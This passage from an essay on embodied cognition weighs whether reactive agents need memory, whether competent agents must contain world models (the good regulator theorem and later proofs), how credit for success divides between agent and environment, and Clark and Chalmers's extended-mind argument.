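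An agent that can tell the rooms apart collects *R* at every step, for a total of *R*/(1 − *γ*). An agent that always presses the same button can at best win once. It then arrives in the room where that button costs *R* and stays there for ever, so its total is

*R* − *γR*/(1 − *γ*)

With *R* = 10 and *γ* = 0.9, the totals for different agents are as follows:

| Agent | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Can tell the rooms apart | 100 |
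| Presses A and B alternately | At least 80 |
| Presses either button at random | 0 on average |
| Always presses the same button | At most −80 |

An agent without memory does better here by acting at random than by following any fixed rule, because random actions get it out of the losing room. It still does far worse than an agent that can tell the rooms apart. Singh and colleagues point out that both gaps grow with *R* and so can be arbitrarily large. There is therefore no general guarantee that an agent that confuses only a few situations will do almost as well without memory as with it.

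An agent that alternates between the buttons does nearly as well as one that can see which room it is in, but it has to remember which button it pressed last. A robot with a body might not need that memory. If each press turned it to face the other button, and it could sense which button it was facing, a reactive rule to press the button in front would be enough. This is consistent with the proof, which assumes that the agent gets the same reading whatever it has done. That assumption holds on the rail in the T-maze but not in the open corridor.

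Even when a good reactive rule exists, it can be hard to find. In 1994 Michael Littman proved that finding the best fixed rule without memory is NP-hard, meaning that a fast general method could also be used to solve a large family of difficult problems quickly. Gauci and colleagues needed a very long search to find the six numbers that controlled their clustering robots.

These results concern the worst case, and ordinary tasks may be much easier. *Learning Policies with External Memory*, a paper on agents that can sense only part of their situation, notes that rules without memory do fairly well in many such tasks. The mathematics shows that anyone who relies on a reactive mechanism has to check that the situations it confuses don't matter, much as Horswill checked Polly's carpet, but it doesn't show that such mechanisms are usually poor.

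### Whether the world only holds the representation instead

A critic can say that the robot in the T-maze still has a representation of the cue, but keeps it in the corridor. This is partly right. At the junction, something has to differ between trials with a light on the left and trials with a light on the right, or no controller could do better than chance. The information therefore has to be somewhere, although the surroundings can save the agent from storing it internally.

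Whether the robot's position counts as a representation depends on the definition, as it did for the governor and the ant. The position meets Haugeland's conditions fairly well, because the cue is gone, the position coordinates the robot's turn with the absent cue, and in the larger maze different positions correspond to different destinations. It does worse by Ramsey's standard, because being close to the left wall merely causes the robot to turn left, as a firing pin causes a round to fire. If a representation has to be an inner state, the position doesn't qualify.

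Whether an agent is able to move can determine where it keeps the information a task requires. Garner and Egbert describe another result from Beer and Williams' agents, which had to compare the sizes of two objects that fell one after the other. Agents that could move while the first object fell recorded its size in their own position. The network retained the size only when the researchers stopped the agent from moving during that time.

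This undermines a common argument for inner representations. The cue in the T-maze is gone by the time the robot has to act on it, which makes the task representation-hungry in Clark and Toribio's sense, yet the robot can solve it without storing anything internally. So if an animal acts on something it can no longer sense, we cannot conclude that its brain holds a record until we have ruled out that its posture, its position or marks it has left carry the information. The stilts experiment rules these out fairly well for desert ants, because the bare test channel held no trace of how they had walked out.

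The explanation claim is stronger. A tight doorway in the corridor would cut the reactive robot's success from 100 to 50 per cent without any change to its controller, and nobody could predict that by studying the controller alone. Even if the robot's position counts as a relocated representation, an explanation of the robot's success still has to mention the corridor, because that is where the representation is.

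But the corridor stores the cue only with the controller's help. The robot's position carries the information only because the controller steers towards the light, and that information is useful only because the controller then follows the nearer wall. A marble rolling down the middle would pass the same light, but its position at the junction would carry no information about it.

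## Whether success shows that an agent has a model of its world

The interactionists and their critics disagree, secondly, about whether an agent can succeed reliably without a model of its world. Perhaps every agent needs one, however simple it looks. Even the six numbers that control Gauci and colleagues' clustering robots may contain information about the robots' surroundings. Since 1970, several researchers have tried to settle the question with a proof. The strength of each result depends on how much the agent must be able to do and on what counts as a model.

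### The good regulator theorem

W. Ross Ashby, the cyberneticist who had insisted on modelling organism and environment together, and the engineer Roger Conant made the best-known attempt to show that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. They expected the result, published in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970), to apply to brains and to give neurology a theoretical basis.

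In their set-up, events in the system (*S*) and the regulator's actions (*R*) together determine an outcome (*Z*). One of their examples is a hunter shooting at a pheasant. *S* includes the movements of the bird and the gun, *R* is what happens in the hunter's brain, and *Z* is whether the shot hits. A regulator is optimal if it makes the outcome vary as little as possible. They measure the variation by entropy, which is zero if the outcome is always the same and grows as the outcomes become more evenly spread:

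*H*(*Z*) = −Σ *p*(*z*) log *p*(*z*)

An optimal regulator's responses to a given event must all lead to the same outcome. If they led to different outcomes, the regulator could favour whichever one was already more common overall. That would make the outcomes less evenly spread and so lower the entropy, which means the regulator was not optimal. Since one response to each event is enough, the simplest optimal regulator always responds to the same event with the same action. Its actions are then a function of the system's events, which is what Conant and Ashby mean by calling it a model.

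Conant and Ashby's proof does not cover every good regulator, despite the title of their paper. A regulator that picks at random between two equally good actions can be optimal without being a model in their sense. They admit this, and reply that such regulators are unnecessarily complex.

A more serious problem is that their definition of a model requires very little. Suppose a stallholder keeps her goods dry by leaving an awning up all year. The goods are always dry, so the awning is an optimal regulator. Its position is also a function of the weather, since a function can have the same value everywhere, so by their definition the awning is a model of the weather. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) object to the theorem for this reason in *General agents contain world models*, and they are right that a regulator whose actions never vary gives no evidence of a model.

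In the blog post *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), John Wentworth points out that the proof also assumes that the regulator knows the state of the system perfectly. He then gives conditions under which an agent must retain a model. For example, a woman looks at the sky at breakfast and learns at noon whether she has to decide about having a picnic, hanging out the washing or painting a fence. Each is worth doing only if the chance of rain is below a certain limit, and the limits differ. If the picnic were the only possibility, she could decide at breakfast and remember just a yes or a no. But to decide well about whichever one comes up, she has to remember roughly how likely rain is.

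Wentworth proves a general version of this. If an agent decides optimally, retains as little information as it can, and faces a wide enough range of possible tasks that it learns about only later, then what it retains must correspond exactly to the probabilities it should assign to the states of the system. The proof would apply equally if the agent kept this information in a written note, so it does not show that the model has to be in the agent's head. But it does suggest that an agent needs a model because it has to be ready for many tasks, not because it succeeds at one.

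### Reading beliefs off a thermostat

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) try to keep the claim about every regulator by changing what "model" means. They treat the agent and its environment as two machines that interact in steps. At each step the agent's state determines an action, the environment changes and produces a sensor reading, and the reading changes the agent's state.

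An observer first chooses a good set of all the combinations of agent state and environment state that count as success. The agent is a good regulator if the observer can find a regulating set inside the good set. A regulating set has one or more combinations, each of which always leads to a combination in the same set. If the agent and its environment start in the regulating set, they never leave the good set.

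The observer can then attribute beliefs to the agent. If *x* is the agent's state and *R* is now the regulating set, the agent believes that the environment is in one of the states that *R* pairs with *x*:

*ψ*(*x*) = {*y* : (*x*, *y*) is in *R*}

Take a thermostat that controls a heater. The room warms by 1 degree per step when the heater is on and cools by 1 degree when it is off. After each step, the thermostat switches the heater off if the temperature is 21 or above, and on if it is 20 or below. The good set contains every combination with a temperature from 19 to 22, and each of these leads to the following:

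| Heater now | At 19 | At 20 | At 21 | At 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | 20, on | 21, off | 22, off | 23, too hot |
| Off | 18, too cold | 19, on | 20, on | 21, off |

"On at 20" leads to "off at 21", which leads back to "on at 20", so these two combinations form a regulating set, {(on, 20), (off, 21)}. An observer who uses this set will say that the thermostat is certain the room is at exactly 20 degrees when the heater is on, and at exactly 21 when it is off.

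The largest regulating set leaves out only the two combinations that immediately go out of range. With this set, the thermostat is less certain. It believes the temperature is 19, 20 or 21 when the heater is on, and 20, 21 or 22 when the heater is off.

Virgo and colleagues prove that such beliefs always change consistently with the evidence. For example, when the heater is on, the thermostat believes that the room is at 19, 20 or 21. After a step of heating, the room must be at 20, 21 or 22. If the sensor now indicates 21 or above, a careful reasoner would conclude that the room is at 21 or 22. The thermostat switches the heater off, and so believes that the room is at 20, 21 or 22. This belief is less precise than it could be, but it includes every temperature that is still possible, and Virgo and colleagues allow an agent to forget in this way. They also prove that a good regulator always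 believes that its goal is being met, and that any agent with consistent beliefs of this kind about its actual environment is a good regulator.

So every good regulator can be interpreted as having a model of its environment. But the same thermostat can be interpreted as either certain or unsure of the temperature. Suppose a draught keeps the room at 20 for a step while the heater is on. On the first interpretation, the thermostat believed this was impossible, while on the second it considered 20 possible. The second interpretation is more useful to somebody who expects draughts, but the thermostat behaves the same way under both.

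Virgo and colleagues accept that the beliefs belong to the observer as much as to the agent. The observer decides what to treat as the agent, what its goal is and which regulating set to use. They compare this with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, in which people treat a system as if it had beliefs and goals. They add that the choice is not arbitrary, because an interpretation works only if the system behaves in a certain pattern.

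Even so, the theorem's standard for having a model is very low. Apart from a modelling choice about the order of events, the definitions are the same for agent and environment. An observer could therefore reverse the first interpretation and say that whenever the room is at 20 degrees, it believes with certainty that the heater is on. Few people who think that intelligence requires a model would accept a kind of model that a room can have.

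Virgo and colleagues answer part of this worry well by pointing out that some models are trivial. A doorstop holding a door open has only one state, so the belief attributed to it never changes, however complicated the events around it. A detective questions witnesses and rules out suspects, and the beliefs attributed to the detective change with each discovery. Virgo and colleagues place many simple artificial agents, including Braitenberg's vehicles and Beer's circle catcher, between the doorstop and the detective.

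The important question is therefore how much the attributed beliefs vary with the agent's state, and Virgo and colleagues do not yet have a way to measure this. Their theorem reconciles the two sides only by defining a model so broadly that success at a task is no evidence that the agent has an interesting one.

### What an agent's choices reveal

Richens and colleagues require much more of the agent. It must be able to pursue many different goals, and it is told which one to pursue each time. Its policy determines the next action from the goal and everything that has happened so far.

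The simplest goals are to reach a certain state now, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals combine these in sequence or as alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal, *n*, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

The agent may sometimes fail. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal with probability 0.8, an agent with a failure rate *δ* of 0.25 must achieve it with probability at least 0.8 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.6. It must meet this standard for every goal up to depth *n*. The environment has a finite number of states. The agent can recognise each state and reach it from any other, and the effects of the agent's actions follow fixed probabilities.

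Let *p* be the probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular result. Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who has the agent's policy can work out an estimate, *p̂*, such that

|*p̂* − *p*| ≤ √[2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))]

Estimates like this for every state, action and result make up a world model, because anyone who has them can predict what any series of actions would do.

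The method is to offer the agent a series of either-or goals and see what it does first. For example, a robot might be in a building with a stiff door that opens on half of all pushes. Someone who doesn't know this asks the robot to light either a red lamp or a green lamp, then push the door 25 times. If the robot chooses red, it succeeds if the door opens at most *k* times, and if it chooses green, it succeeds if the door opens more than *k* times.

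If *k* is 3, the robot should light the green lamp, because the door will almost certainly open more than three times. If *k* is 20, it should light the red one. The questioner starts with *k* = 0 and raises it until the robot changes lamps. A perfect robot will change at 12 or 13, since the two alternatives are equally likely when *k* is 12. The questioner then estimates *p* as 12/25 = 0.48 or 13/25 = 0.52. The robot doesn't have to push the door, because its choice of lamp shows which alternative it is pursuing.

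Each push involves two sub-goals, one for the push and one for its result, and lighting the lamp is another. The goal therefore has a depth of 2 × 25 + 1 = 51. With *p* = 0.5 and no failures, the theorem guarantees that the error is at most √(0.5/50) = 0.1. The same formula gives the following limits for other agents:

| Goal depth | No failures | Failure rate 50% | Failure rate 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
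| 51 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| 501 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| 5,001 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

Even an agent that does only a tenth as well as possible reveals an accurate model if its goals are deep enough. The limit on the model's error is less informative for rare events. If the door opened on only 1 push in 100, the limit at depth 51 would be 0.02, twice the probability itself. An agent can therefore be competent without knowing much about rare events.

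Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of experience, with ten agents for each amount, then estimated the probabilities from the agents' choices. The average errors include these:

| Steps of experience | Goals up to depth 10 | Up to depth 50 | Up to depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
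| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Deeper goals hardly helped when the agent had little experience, presumably because it had little knowledge to reveal. The method worked well on average, even though every agent failed completely at some goals and so fell outside the theorem's guarantee. However, Richens and colleagues had built these agents to learn an explicit model and plan with it. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover a model from an agent that has one, while the evidence that agents built in other ways have a model is the theorem's proof.

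### How much competence the theorem requires

The result does not extend to agents whose goals concern only what happens next. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect policy for such goals puts no limit on any of the probabilities. Suppose a robot wants to get through a door on its next move, and always chooses the left door over the right. This choice is optimal whether both doors always open or neither ever does, so it shows only that the left door is at least as likely to open as the right.

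Between these extremes, the theorem gradually becomes informative. For the half-and-half door, goals that involve a single push have a depth of 3, and the theorem guarantees only that the error is at most 0.5, which rules out nothing.

The theorem is also less surprising given the goals it uses. A robot that chooses the right lamp for every value of *k* is in effect estimating how often the door will open, which it could not do so well without information about the door. Animals and robots seldom have to do anything like this. However, the proof requires competence at only a small set of these goals, and other sets of goals may also work.

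Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, shows that much simpler goals are enough. Each goal offers a choice between two sequences, such as the door opening once or staying shut three times in a row. If a perfect robot prefers the door opening once, then *p*, the probability that the door opens, is at least (1 − *p*)³, so *p* is at least 0.318. If it also prefers the door staying shut twice in a row to the door opening once, then *p* is at most (1 − *p*)², so *p* is at most 0.382.

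Cifuentes also extends the theorem to agents that choose at random, as long as their failure rate is below one half. An agent that chose its lamp by tossing a coin would always do at least half as well as possible, but its choices would reveal nothing. For the half-and-half door with 25 pushes and no failures, allowing random choices raises the guaranteed error from 0.10 to about 0.18.

A further extension covers agents that can observe their environment only partly, or not at all. Cifuentes admits that this is counterintuitive, since it seems to mean that an agent could know a world in which it can't tell where it is. This is possible because such an agent can light the right lamp and then move at random. It has unlimited time, so it will eventually push the door 25 times, though it will never know that it has. To choose the right lamp, it still has to know how often the door opens.

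This works only because the goals refer to states the agent cannot observe. If every state looks the same to an agent and its goals concern only what it observes, it can achieve them perfectly without knowing anything about the door. Cifuentes adds that the result might also fail if the agent had to hurry. Real agents usually have to hurry, and they judge success by what they can observe, so this extension applies to few of them.

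Richens and colleagues present their theorem as an answer to Brooks, who held that it is better to use the world as its own model. The theorem has little bearing on his robots. It does not apply to Herbert, for example, which collected cans and could not be given any other task. But Brooks also expected his approach to extend eventually to human intelligence, and the theorem has more bearing on that expectation. People can take on an enormous range of new goals, and if they do so as well as the theorem requires, their behaviour must contain a great deal of information about the effects of their actions. Brooks could accept this, since he allowed partial models suited to particular tasks, but designers following his approach would still need a way to get that information into the robot.

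An agent may need to know still more to cope with new environments. In earlier work, Richens and Everitt proved that an agent that adapts to enough changes in its environment must have learned which things cause which. Suppose that whenever a lamp in a greenhouse comes on, the lamp and the air both warm up. A robot there may achieve all its goals without knowing whether the lamp heats the air, but it would need to know this if somebody fitted a bulb that gives off no heat.

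### Whether the agent uses the model

An agent might not use a model that someone can extract from its policy. A forester can work out past rainfall from a tree's rings, but the tree doesn't use that information. The analogy is imperfect, because a policy guides what the agent does, while old rings have little effect on how a tree grows. Richens and colleagues make the same distinction, saying they have proved that the model exists but not that the agent plans with it.

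The robot with the lamps shows how large the gap can be between succeeding and having a model of the world. A programmer could give it a table with 26 rows, one for each value of *k* from 0 to 25, with "green" in the rows for 0 to 11 and "red" in the rest. After lighting a lamp, the robot goes to the door and keeps pushing. It doesn't need to count how often the door opens, because nothing it does will change that. Nor does it need to remember that it has already chosen, since it can see the lit lamp.

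This robot is a reactive mechanism, because its action depends only on its current goal and what it senses now. Yet anyone who reads the table can tell that the door opens about half the time. A policy without memory can therefore contain a world model if it serves enough different goals, so we can't conclude that an agent has no model just because it has no memory.

Cifuentes has an even simpler example, in which an agent moves left or right along a row of five positions. Each move has some chance of failing, and the chance depends on the direction. For one goal, the best policy is always to move in the more reliable direction. An agent that follows it doesn't have to sense anything, but its choice reveals which direction is more reliable.

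Whether the table is a representation depends on the definition. It contains information about the door, but each row only links a goal to a lamp, and no part of the table stands in for the door while the robot works out what to do. It probably fails Ramsey's standard. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that people use "world model" for many things, including learned simulators and video generators, and that even a policy can count as implicitly containing one. A critic of representations can accept world models in this last sense without changing their view.

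A second robot might store one number, its estimate of how often the door opens, and use it to calculate which lamp to light. It makes the same choices as the robot with the table, so questioning the two would yield the same model. A change in the door would reveal the difference between using that model and merely containing it. If the door gets stiffer and opens on only a fifth of pushes, the second robot has to revise only its one number for all its choices to be right again. The robot with the table has to correct seven rows, for the values of *k* from 5 to 11, and learning the right answer for one of them won't improve the others.

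A defender of representations can fairly reply that nobody could build a general agent as a table. Cifuentes notes that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with their depth, so a complete table would soon be impossibly large. An agent with limited memory has to use the same information for many goals, and an obvious way to do that is to store it once. Wentworth's theorem about retaining as little as possible supports this good argument. But the argument goes beyond what Richens and colleagues proved, because it depends on the limits of the agent's memory as well as on what the agent can do.

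### Maps in agents that cannot see

To find out whether an agent uses a model, researchers can look inside it and change what they find. *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (Wijmans, Savva and colleagues, 2023) did this with simulated agents in virtual copies of real houses. Each agent had to reach a point specified relative to its start, such as 5 m north and 2 m west. It could sense its own position and heading but had no vision or touch, so it could detect a wall only when it failed to move forward. Its controller was a neural network with a general-purpose memory, and nobody had designed any part of it to hold a map.

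The agents trained by Wijmans and colleagues reached the goal in 95.1% of trials in houses they had never encountered. Their routes scored 62.9 on a scale where 100 means always arriving by the shortest path. For comparison, the researchers tested a rule inspired by insects: head for the goal and follow any wall that gets in the way. An agent using this rule always reached the goal, but scored only 46.0 even with a hint about which way to turn at each wall. Simple wall-following was therefore enough to reach the goal, but not to match the efficiency of the trained agents' routes.

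The agents depended heavily on memory. When the researchers limited it to the latest observation, success fell almost to zero, and performance kept improving until the memory covered about 1,000 steps. Because these agents had learned with their memory intact, the result does not show that every agent would have to rely on memory.

The researchers then gave a second agent the memory that the first had when it arrived, and put the second agent back at the start. It scored 85.0, often taking shortcuts across places the first had gone around. That was 13 points more than with an empty memory, which is a fairer comparison than the first agent's 62.9 because the second agent had its own training and did better than the first even with an empty memory. Memory from an untrained network that was moved along the same route gave no advantage, so the benefit came from what the first agent had learned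 to record. The first agent's memory helped just as much on the way back from the goal to the start, which a list of turns would not obviously do.

Wijmans and colleagues also trained a separate network to draw a floor plan from the agent's memory. Its plans overlapped with the true ones by 32.5% on average, compared with 12.5% for plans drawn from an untrained agent's memory. This is weaker evidence than the transplant, because the drawing network had learned what houses are like and could add a second wall to make a corridor when the agent had touched only one. The agent's memory also kept little trace of detours that had led nowhere.

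The researchers found no conclusive evidence of maps when they tried to recover floor plans from agents that could see. Yet a sighted agent that other researchers had trained on more houses reached its goal in 94.0% of trials, about as often as the blind agents. A high success rate therefore does not by itself show that an agent has a map. Wijmans and colleagues suspect that maps form only when an agent has no easier solution. An interactionist would expect this, because an agent that can see the wall has less need to remember it. But the sighted agents may still have maps, stored in a form that the drawing network could not read.

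Later researchers looked more closely at what such agents store and whether they use it. *A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning* (2024) describes agents trained with different access to a landmark and a shortcut. Activity across many of their artificial neurons indicated which path they were on and may reflect a planned route. In *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments* (2025), researchers trained an agent on randomly generated mazes and analysed agent and maze as a single dynamical system. Disturbing the neural activity patterns most closely related to its behaviour made the agent navigate much worse.

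If damaging certain patterns inside an agent ruins its performance, that is evidence that the agent uses them, but not that they form a map. Damaging a car's steering linkage also ruins its steering, though the linkage represents nothing about the road. Altering a record in a particular way and predicting the resulting mistake would be more convincing, as when biologists put ants on stilts and the ants ran too far.

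Agents do not always form good maps on their own. *Spatially-Enhanced Recurrent Memory for Long-Range Mapless Navigation via End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identifies efficient mapping as a particular difficulty for robots that learn to navigate without an explicit map.

An agent's behaviour can affect whether it forms a map of its world. *Exploratory Experience Shapes the Geometry of Predictive Representations* (2026) trained the same kind of network to predict an agent's next position and reward in a maze, varying only how often the agent explored and how often it sought rewards. Exploring agents developed internal states arranged like the maze, but this arrangement was disrupted in reward-driven agents. Networks trained on the recorded paths of mice differed similarly, depending on how widely each mouse had explored.

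## Whether intelligence belongs to the pair or to the agent

Two researchers could agree on how much memory an agent needs and whether it has a model of its world, but still disagree about whether its intelligence belongs to the agent alone. One might credit only the agent for its success. The other might say that the intelligence belongs to the agent and its environment together (the attribution claim), or even that parts of the environment are parts of the agent's mind (the constitution claim). Arguments for both claims usually start from the explanation claim, that explaining an agent's success requires describing its environment, and this third dispute is about what follows from it.

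### From explaining success to sharing the credit

The argument for attributing intelligence to the pair is that we call an agent intelligent because it succeeds, and it succeeds because it fits its environment. We can see this fit only by looking at both. Intelligence is therefore a kind of fit between agent and environment, and it belongs to both.

In *The Dynamically Extended Mind*, Froese and colleagues also argue that if cognition is a relation between an agent and its environment, it cannot be located in the brain. One column of text can be to the right of another, for example, but the relation "to the right of" is not located in either column. They admit that this argument will not persuade their critics, who deny that cognition is a relation between agent and environment.

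Some properties belong to several things together. Brancazio (2023), in *Interactive agential dynamics*, discusses a standard computer model of flocking, in which each bird repeatedly turns to the average heading of its neighbours. The flock lines up unless random disturbances are too strong. A lone bird cannot be lined up with anything, so the alignment must belong to the group or to the interactions between its members. Brancazio prefers to attribute it to the interactions and argues that they deserve study in their own right.

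Other properties, like the sharpness of Simon's knife, belong to one thing even though they show only in the presence of another. Explaining how sugar dissolves in water requires describing both, but solubility belongs to the sugar, which is just as soluble in a dry tin. Solubility is a disposition, meaning that it concerns what a thing would do in certain conditions. Someone who holds that intelligence belongs to the agent can argue that it is a disposition too. A desert ant trapped in a jar still has the ability to run home.

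This reply works even when the disposition depends on things outside the object that has it. A ten-pound note can buy lunch only because shops accept it, and it loses that power if the central bank withdraws it, although the paper stays the same. People still attribute the value to the note, not to the note and the shops together.

This dispositional reply blocks the direct inference to the attribution claim, but it doesn't prove that intelligence is a disposition of the agent. Whether it is depends on what we use the word "intelligence" for. A single success, such as one ant reaching one nest, seems to involve the ant and the ground equally, much as a collision involves both cars. But when people call an agent intelligent, they usually want to predict how it will do somewhere else, without the original environment.

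### How far the credit divides

Such predictions are not always possible. Suppose that two delivery robots, A and B, work in a carpeted building (environment 1) and a tiled one (environment 2). Robot A treats every visible edge as an obstacle, as Polly did, so it manages well on plain carpet but keeps stopping on tiles. Robot B drives only where it can see a regular grid of lines, so it manages well only on tiles. These invented figures give the proportion of deliveries that each robot completes:

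| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Agent B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

On average, neither the choice of robot nor the choice of building affects the success rate. But a robot in the right building succeeds nine times as often as one in the wrong building. All the variation comes from the combination of robot and building, so there is no sensible way to divide the credit for robot A's success on carpet between the robot and the carpet.

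Now suppose that A has a better vision system and B has a motor that keeps cutting out:

| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.85 |
| Agent B | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.5 |

In the second table, changing the robot changes the average by 0.7 and changing the building changes it by only 0.1, so it would be a mistake to credit them equally. We can reconstruct each figure by adding separate contributions from the robot and the building to the overall average of 0.5. Robot A adds 0.35 and carpet adds 0.05, which gives A's result of 0.9 on carpet. The same method gives 0.5 for every combination in the first table and is wrong by 0.4 each time.

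How far we can divide credit between agent and environment therefore varies from case to case, and we have to compare several agents in several environments to find out. The experiments on insects at lamps did some of this by varying both the position of the light and the kind of insect.

The dispositional reply still holds for the first table. Sugar dissolves in water but not in turpentine, and the reverse is true of beeswax. Chemists still attribute solubility to the sugar or the wax, rather than to its pairing with a solvent, and specify which solvent they mean. In the same way, we can say that robot A is good on carpet, but we can call it the better robot overall only if the carpeted building counts for more. If nine deliveries in ten are to that building, A's average rises to 0.82 and B's falls to 0.18. In the second table, A leads by 0.7 however we weight the buildings.

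### Averaging over every environment

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the artificial intelligence researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence using this kind of weighted average. They describe it as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The agent sends actions to an environment, which returns observations and rewards. The total reward in any one environment is at most 1. The definition covers every environment whose behaviour, including any randomness, a computer program could specify.

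If *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward that agent *π* can expect in environment *μ*, its universal intelligence is

*Υ*(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

where the sum runs over all these environments and *K*(*μ*) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight. Some such scheme is necessary because there are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all count equally.

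Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Someone who sees the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 will expect 10 to come next. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 fits the first four numbers equally well, but it gives 58 as the fifth. The weights ensure that agents do better on average by guessing 10.

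On this measure, the chess computer Deep Blue scores very low, because it excels in one environment and fails in almost all the others. Legg and Hutter rank it below a basic program that tries various actions and keeps a table of which ones worked. The measure is in effect a mathematical version of the dispositional reply, because it treats intelligence as a property of the agent alone. The formula includes environments, but they are the same for every agent, so any difference between two scores must come from the agents.

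The weights are the weak point of Legg and Hutter's measure. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to relate intelligence to performance in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Even people who accept Occam's razor have to choose a reference machine, the computer whose programs they measure. A program short in one language may be long in another. Legg and Hutter thought this choice hardly mattered for measuring complexity, because a translation program of fixed length can convert one language into the other.

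But a few bits can change which robot scores higher. Suppose the carpeted building's program is three bits shorter than the tiled building's on one reference machine. The carpeted building then has eight times the weight. If only these two environments count, robot A in the first table averages 0.81 and robot B 0.19. On a machine where the tiled building's program is three bits shorter, the robots swap scores.

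Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that the same thing can happen to any ranking of this kind. They consider AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run and that has the highest possible score on a given reference machine. They then construct an environment that gives zero reward for ever if the agent takes AIXI's first action, and full reward for ever if it takes any other. Another reference machine gives this environment 99% of the weight. On that machine AIXI scores at most 0.01, while an agent with a different first action can score at least 0.99. For the original environments, changing machines is equivalent to adding about seven bits to every program, so even a short translation program between the machines does not prevent this.

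They also prove that every agent a computer could run, even one that does nothing, comes as close as we like to the top score on some machine. They conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

Leike and Hutter call these contrived machines unnatural, but they know of no good way to define a natural one. One researcher tried to weight machines by how easily they can simulate one another, but found that the calculation has no solution. We could instead require a machine whose programs have short translations into those of some standard machine, but then we would have to choose the standard machine.

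Leike and Hutter prove that no agent does at least as well as another in every computable environment and better in some. At the point where two agents first act differently, some environment always rewards one choice and punishes the other forever. Robot A beats robot B under any weighting in the second table only because the table leaves such environments out.

None of this supports the attribution claim, because the score varies with the chosen reference machine, not with where the agent is. It does mean that people who use "more intelligent", like people who use "soluble", need to make clear which environments they mean.

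### Otto's notebook

A supporter of the constitution claim can agree that intelligence belongs to the agent and still argue that the agent's mind extends into its surroundings. Clark and Chalmers, in *The Extended Mind*, begin with Tetris, a computer game in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Players take about a second to rotate a shape 90 degrees in their heads, but only about 0.3 seconds to rotate it on the screen, including the time to choose the button. They often rotate a shape on the screen to find out whether it fits. Clark and Chalmers compare the button to an imaginary brain implant that does the same job. If rotating the shape with the implant would be part of the player's thinking, they argue, then so is rotating it with the button, because the only difference is location.

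Clark and Chalmers's best-known example concerns belief. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. She believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes the information he needs in a notebook that he always carries. He hears about the exhibition, looks up the address, and also goes to 53rd Street. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto, too, believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked, and that the notebook entry is part of what makes this true. If the entry had been 51st Street, he would have gone there instead, even though nothing inside his body would have been different until he read the page.

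Clark and Chalmers count a notebook as part of its owner's mind only under certain conditions. Otto's qualifies because he rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant, can get at it easily, and trusts it automatically. He also consciously accepted each entry when he wrote it down, though they are less sure that this is necessary.

Adams and Aizawa accuse those who appeal to cases like this of confusing influence with constitution. They joke that on Clark's view a pencil could think that 2 + 2 = 4 because it was coupled to a mathematician. A more serious example is a nerve that is coupled to a muscle and makes it contract without being part of it. Shapiro explains their view with a shovel, which may be essential for digging a hole but does not extend the digger's muscles.

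The examples show that a close connection is not enough. But Clark and Chalmers also argue that Otto's notebook does the same job as Inga's memory, whereas nobody thinks a nerve does the same job as a muscle. Adams and Aizawa therefore still need to show that the notebook's job is different in some way that matters.

One difference Adams and Aizawa propose is that mental states have nonderived content, which doesn't depend on convention, whereas the words in the notebook are about the museum only because of the conventions of English. Clark replies that people can think by picturing overlapping circles, and what the overlap means is also a matter of convention. Adams and Aizawa answer that the convention applies to circles on paper. People may not have been able to picture the circles this way before the convention existed, but they also could not have imagined cars before somebody invented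 them, and that doesn't mean a convention gives a mental image of a car its meaning. This defence is reasonable, but it depends on how mental states get their content, which philosophers dispute.

The other difference is in how brains and notebooks work. Clark suggests that Otto's notebook and his biological memory may look alike at some level of description, such as the storage and retrieval of information. Adams and Aizawa reply that DVD players and digital cameras also process information, but in ways quite unlike a brain. Psychologists have found laws about how people form and recall memories, but Adams and Aizawa see no evidence that such laws also cover combinations of brains and tools.

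Both sides seem right about the level they have chosen. We can predict which street Otto will walk to by treating the notebook entry as a belief. But predicting what he will forget, or how an old address will interfere with a new one, requires knowing whether the information is on paper or in his brain.

### A mind that leans on its surroundings

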